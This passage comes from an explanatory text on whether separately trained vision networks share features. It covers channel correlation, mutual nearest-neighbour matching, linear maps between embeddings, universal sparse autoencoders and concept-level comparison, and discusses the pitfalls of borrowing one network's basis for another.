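| Open sea | 4 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Motorway | 3 | 4 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Meadow | 2 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Car park | 1 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Workshop | 0 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The *correlation* of two columns measures how consistently they rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so B's larger activations don't affect it. For sky and channel 2, the deviations from the column averages are (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (20, 0, 10, −10, −20). Their products add up to 90 and their squares to 10 and 1,000, so the correlation is 90/√(10 × 1,000) = 0.90.

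| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | −0.42 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0.94 | −0.63 | 0.75 |

Sky pairs with channel 2 and wheel with channel 1. Channel 3 also correlates best with wheel, but wheel correlates more strongly with channel 1, so channel 3 stays unmatched under a rule that accepts only *mutual nearest neighbours*.

Five images are far too few in practice. If B had 512 channels that produced random numbers, about five of them would reach a correlation of 0.94 with wheel by chance. A fitted map can produce a chance match even more easily. Predicting sky from B's three channels takes four free numbers, counting an offset, and four numbers can fit almost any five readings. Researchers therefore have to test a map on images they didn't use to fit it.

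The map should also be simple. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a deep network used as the map could create the target's structure from an unrelated network. The comparison would then measure the map's power.

### Separately trained copies of one network

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four convolutional networks that closely followed AlexNet's design. The networks learned the same ImageNet classes, reached about 59% accuracy and differed only in their random starting weights. For two of the networks, they correlated each channel in one with every channel in the same layer of the other, using the whole ImageNet validation set and every grid position.

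| Convolutional layer | Channels with a counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 25% |

Each correlation in the fifth layer was computed over more than eight million positions, so sampling noise can't explain the matches. In the last convolutional layer, where UIBE and its successors work, three quarters of the channels had no counterpart, even though the networks differed only in their random seed. The study illustrates channels with image patches and doesn't name their concepts, so it doesn't rank kinds of concept.

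Some channels may lack matches because the networks divide the same content differently. If one network uses six channels for faces and another uses five, at least one channel has no match of its own, even though both networks represent faces equally well. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted linear maps that predict each channel of one network from a few channels of the other. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels predicted a channel almost as well as all 256 did. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the individual axes within them. Gerasimov and colleagues later found the same for SAEs trained with different seeds.

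In layers 3 to 5, the maps predicted poorly even when they could use every channel. Li and colleagues couldn't explain why, but the fitting procedure is a likely cause. In the fifth layer, the unrestricted map had a larger error (0.484) than a sparse one (0.436), even though the unrestricted fit could have produced the same sparse map. Later work also found better maps. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes a 2021 result in which a single affine layer (a linear map plus an offset) closely matched the inner layers of convolutional networks with the same architecture and different starting weights.

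### Neurons that several designs share

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched for single neurons that recur in very different models. They compared three ResNet50s, two vision transformers and three mainly convolutional image generators. One ResNet50 was trained on class labels, one on image captions and one without labels.

A generator produced 1,600 images, and the other models processed them. The researchers enlarged the activation maps to a common size and correlated neurons from different models across images and positions, regardless of layer. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They counted a generator neuron as shared by the whole group only if it paired with a neuron in every other model.

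About 50 concepts typically emerged for a dataset, far fewer than the 2,048 channels in ResNet50's last convolutional layer alone. For a class of fish, they included the fish, a person's head and hand, and a shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. Broden has no labels for some of these, so a search that starts from its concepts would not find them.

Mutual matching doesn't rule out chance by itself. If two networks have 1,000 neurons each and the correlations between their neurons are pure noise, each of the million possible pairs has a 1 in 1,999 chance of having the highest correlation for both of its neurons. About 500 pairs would therefore pass, even if the rule required each neuron to be the other's single nearest neighbour. Requiring a match in several models removes most of these chance matches, but not correlations that come from context. In one example, a generator and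 a ResNet50 both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct control, though only on transformers, in which untrained networks yielded few mutual matches. The noise calculation therefore overstates how many matches real networks produce by accident. In trained vision models, the number of shared neurons grew in proportion to the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction drops by about 60%.

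Dravid and colleagues attribute this to superposition. They suggest that the most useful features each get their own neuron, which makes them easy to match, while the rest share neurons in mixtures that differ between networks. A neuron without a counterpart may therefore be an unusual mixture of features the networks share, rather than a sign that only one network represents something. Matching individual neurons can't distinguish these cases, but a linear map can help because it can undo the mixing.

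### Carrying a direction through a linear map

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, fitted such maps between many pairs of image models. More than a third of the models were ResNets, including ResNet18 and ResNet50, and the rest were mostly transformers. With **z** as a source network's embedding of a whole image, the map is

h(**z**) = **W**ᵀ**z** + **c**

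and they chose **W** and **c** to minimise the squared distance to the target network's embedding over ImageNet's training images.

A map of this form can convert a detector in the target network into one in the source network. Applying a target detector with direction **w** to the mapped embedding gives **w** · h(**z**) = (**Ww**) · **z** + **w** · **c**, so the same detector in the source network has direction **Ww**, rescaled to length one, with an adjusted threshold. Encoding directions are converted from source to target, since adding **s** to the source embedding shifts the mapped one by **W**ᵀ**s**. Using ResNet18's detectors on ResNet50 would therefore require fitting a map from ResNet50 to ResNet18.

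Moayeri and colleagues found that maps from a wide space to a narrow one worked better than maps in the other direction. For many pairs of networks, the maps accounted for more than 60% of the variance on held-out images. Mapped embeddings also kept much of the target network's accuracy when passed through its classifier. A random fifth of the training images was roughly enough to fit a map.

Mapping a network to CLIP makes it possible to test named concepts, because CLIP can turn a phrase into a vector in the same space as its image embeddings. In a test of 28 visual attributes on a ResNet50, an image with the attribute got a higher reading than an image without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless direction. Parts of objects scored highest, some almost perfectly, and colours scored lowest. ResNet50 may still represent colour well enough, since most of the ImageNet networks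 identified the colour of plain swatches more accurately than CLIP itself. The low scores may instead come from CLIP's vectors for phrases about coloured objects. Most networks recognised written digits only slightly more often than chance, perhaps because digits are of little use for distinguishing ImageNet's classes.

An axis can also recur across networks without being interpretable. In the maps, the leading principal components corresponded nearly one to one, and in the same order, among ResNets trained on class labels and, separately, among those trained without labels. But in the EDDP tests, PCA's axes were the worst match for Broden's concepts on all five networks.

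A map that explains 60% of the variance can still lose a rare concept entirely, because the concept adds little to the total variance and could lie wholly in the remaining 40%. These maps also used embeddings of whole images, so even a good map doesn't guarantee that a detector will mark the right patches.

### One dictionary for several networks

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on three networks at once instead of matching directions after learning them. All three were vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet classes), so the results don't cover convolutional networks. *SPARC* (2025) takes a similar approach and extends the shared concepts to text.

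Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of 6,144 amounts. At every training step, the program picks one network at random, encodes its activations into these amounts, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of all three networks. Each entry in the list therefore has to stand for something that helps reconstruct the activations of every network, even though its direction is a different vector in each.

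Over 1,000 entries fired about equally often in all three networks. An entry can do this while firing on different patches in each network, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted *co-fires*, the patches on which an entry fires in all three. For the roughly 100 entries that contributed most to reconstruction, co-fires made up 50% to 80% of all firings. For the top 1,000, they averaged 27% of firings in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the ViT. The shared entries included colours, curves, thin wiry objects, bolts and dog faces.

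They also report that entries with more co-fires contribute more to reconstruction (a correlation of 0.63) and conclude that the most important concepts are highly universal. Part of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are measured, because an entry that fires often has more chances to co-fire and also has a higher average activation, which the importance measure depends on.

Joint training could have imposed the shared concepts, so the jointly trained decoders were compared with those of SAEs trained on each network alone. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with its matched direction was above 0.5.

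| Network | Shared directions found again |
|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% |
| DINOv2 | 26% |
| ViT | 38% |
| Random directions | 0% |

The matches aren't due to chance, but most of the shared directions have no close match in a dictionary trained on one network. Some of this mismatch may come from variation between SAE seeds, which Choi and colleagues stress, rather than from joint training. Measuring that part would require training a second SAE on each network alone, because a comparison with random directions can't measure it. Thasarathan and colleagues interpret the unmatched directions as concepts that separate training may miss. However, the loss also favors directions that help reconstruct all three networks tolerably well, so some shared directions may not fit any of the networks particularly well.

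Some entries fired for only one network. Those that fired only for DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. DINOv2 is trained to produce consistent embeddings for different crops of an image, which may be why it represents geometry that the other networks don't.

### Comparing networks concept by concept

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, tested directly whether one network contains another's concepts. They compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, as well as ResNet50 with a small transformer and two pairs of transformers. They used CRAFT's method to extract ten concepts per class from one network's penultimate layer. They then fitted a sparse linear map to predict the amount of each concept from the other network's activations, and correlated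 the predicted and true amounts.

When one network's concepts were predicted from another's activations, most had a correlation above 0.6. Predicting a network's concepts from its own activations gave clearly higher correlations, so imperfect fitting doesn't fully explain the lower ones between networks. A control experiment tested whether the method can recognise when a network lacks a concept. One ResNet18 learned to associate a pink square with a species of duck, and another learned to ignore the square. The correlation for the pink-square concept was about zero, while two other concepts for the same class still matched closely.

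Two ResNet18s trained on bird photographs with different seeds had highly similar concepts when compared through a linear map. This is compatible with the many unmatched channels in AlexNet, because those were matched one to one, whereas a linear map can combine channels. Similarities were also usually lower when Kondapaneni and colleagues matched the two networks' extracted concepts one by one. One network's factorisation may put a dog's ears and snout into one concept while the other's separates them. For the same reason, running UIBE or EDDP on each of two networks and comparing the directions could understate what the networks share.

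Some of the poorly predicted concepts mattered to the classifier. ResNet50 had one for hands lifting a barbell, which the map from the transformer couldn't reproduce, and another that joined a rugby player's arms with the ball, which ResNet18 reproduced badly. The network's answers changed more often when the researchers replaced the true amounts of important concepts with poor predictions. Training data alone can create such differences between networks. A ResNet18 trained on cars and birds had a concept for racing stripes that one trained only on birds couldn't reproduce.

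Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. It covers 162 models, 99 of them convolutional, and 22,248 photographs of objects. For each model, they computed the similarity between its representations of every pair of photographs, then used a form of NMF to break the resulting table down into 50 *dimensions*. Each dimension has one number per photograph, so researchers can compare dimensions between models of any width. A dimension need not correspond to a direction in the layer, however, because the similarity measure isn't linear.

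They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and scored each dimension by its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models. They subtracted the agreement found after shuffling one model's photographs, so a score of 0 means chance agreement. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model had a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimension scored well below the level of agreement the method could detect. Untrained networks scored near 0.

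People then looked at the top 64 photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% had a theme involving a kind of object, such as animals or food. Interpretable dimensions that few models shared mostly captured visual properties such as colour and texture.

In a comparison of 64 models trained on the same ImageNet classes, 34 of them convolutional, architecture had no significant effect on how widely a model's dimensions were shared. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect. The training task made a clearer difference. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 ResNet50s that had learned different tasks from the same images. Average sharing scores for each type of task ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. Among the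 25, those trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest.

Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarity table as shared dimensions did. The correlation between how widely a dimension is shared and how much it contributes was 0.01. This result, from a method that doesn't train the models' dimensions to match, counts against the conclusion drawn from the shared SAE that important concepts tend to be universal.

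### Using one network's basis on another

Networks may share features because they are trained on images of the same world and so learn similar representations of it. If this were the full explanation, a good linear map would be enough to make a basis from ResNet18 work on ResNet50. The mapped detectors would mark nearly the same patches as they did on ResNet18, and learning a new basis on ResNet50 would add little.

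If networks also have features of their own, a borrowed basis would work for common objects and parts but would leave out whatever only ResNet50 represents. ResNet18's 512 directions can span at most a quarter of ResNet50's 2,048 dimensions, and the borrowed basis would not show that the rest was missing. It would also contain detectors for concepts that ResNet50 lacks, because a linear map returns the closest substitute for a missing concept. The transformer's closest substitute for ResNet50's concept of hands lifting a barbell responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. A user who kept the old name for such a substitute would describe the new network wrongly.

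Linear maps can recover much of one network's content from another, especially objects and their parts, but individual axes often don't recur, even when the same network is retrained from a different random seed. Some features that matter to a classifier also have no good counterpart in other networks.

A user can catch false substitutes by running both networks on new, unlabeled images, correlating each borrowed detector's readings with the original's, and discarding the detectors with low correlations. This kind of check cannot find features that only the new network has, so finding them still requires learning a basis on that network.
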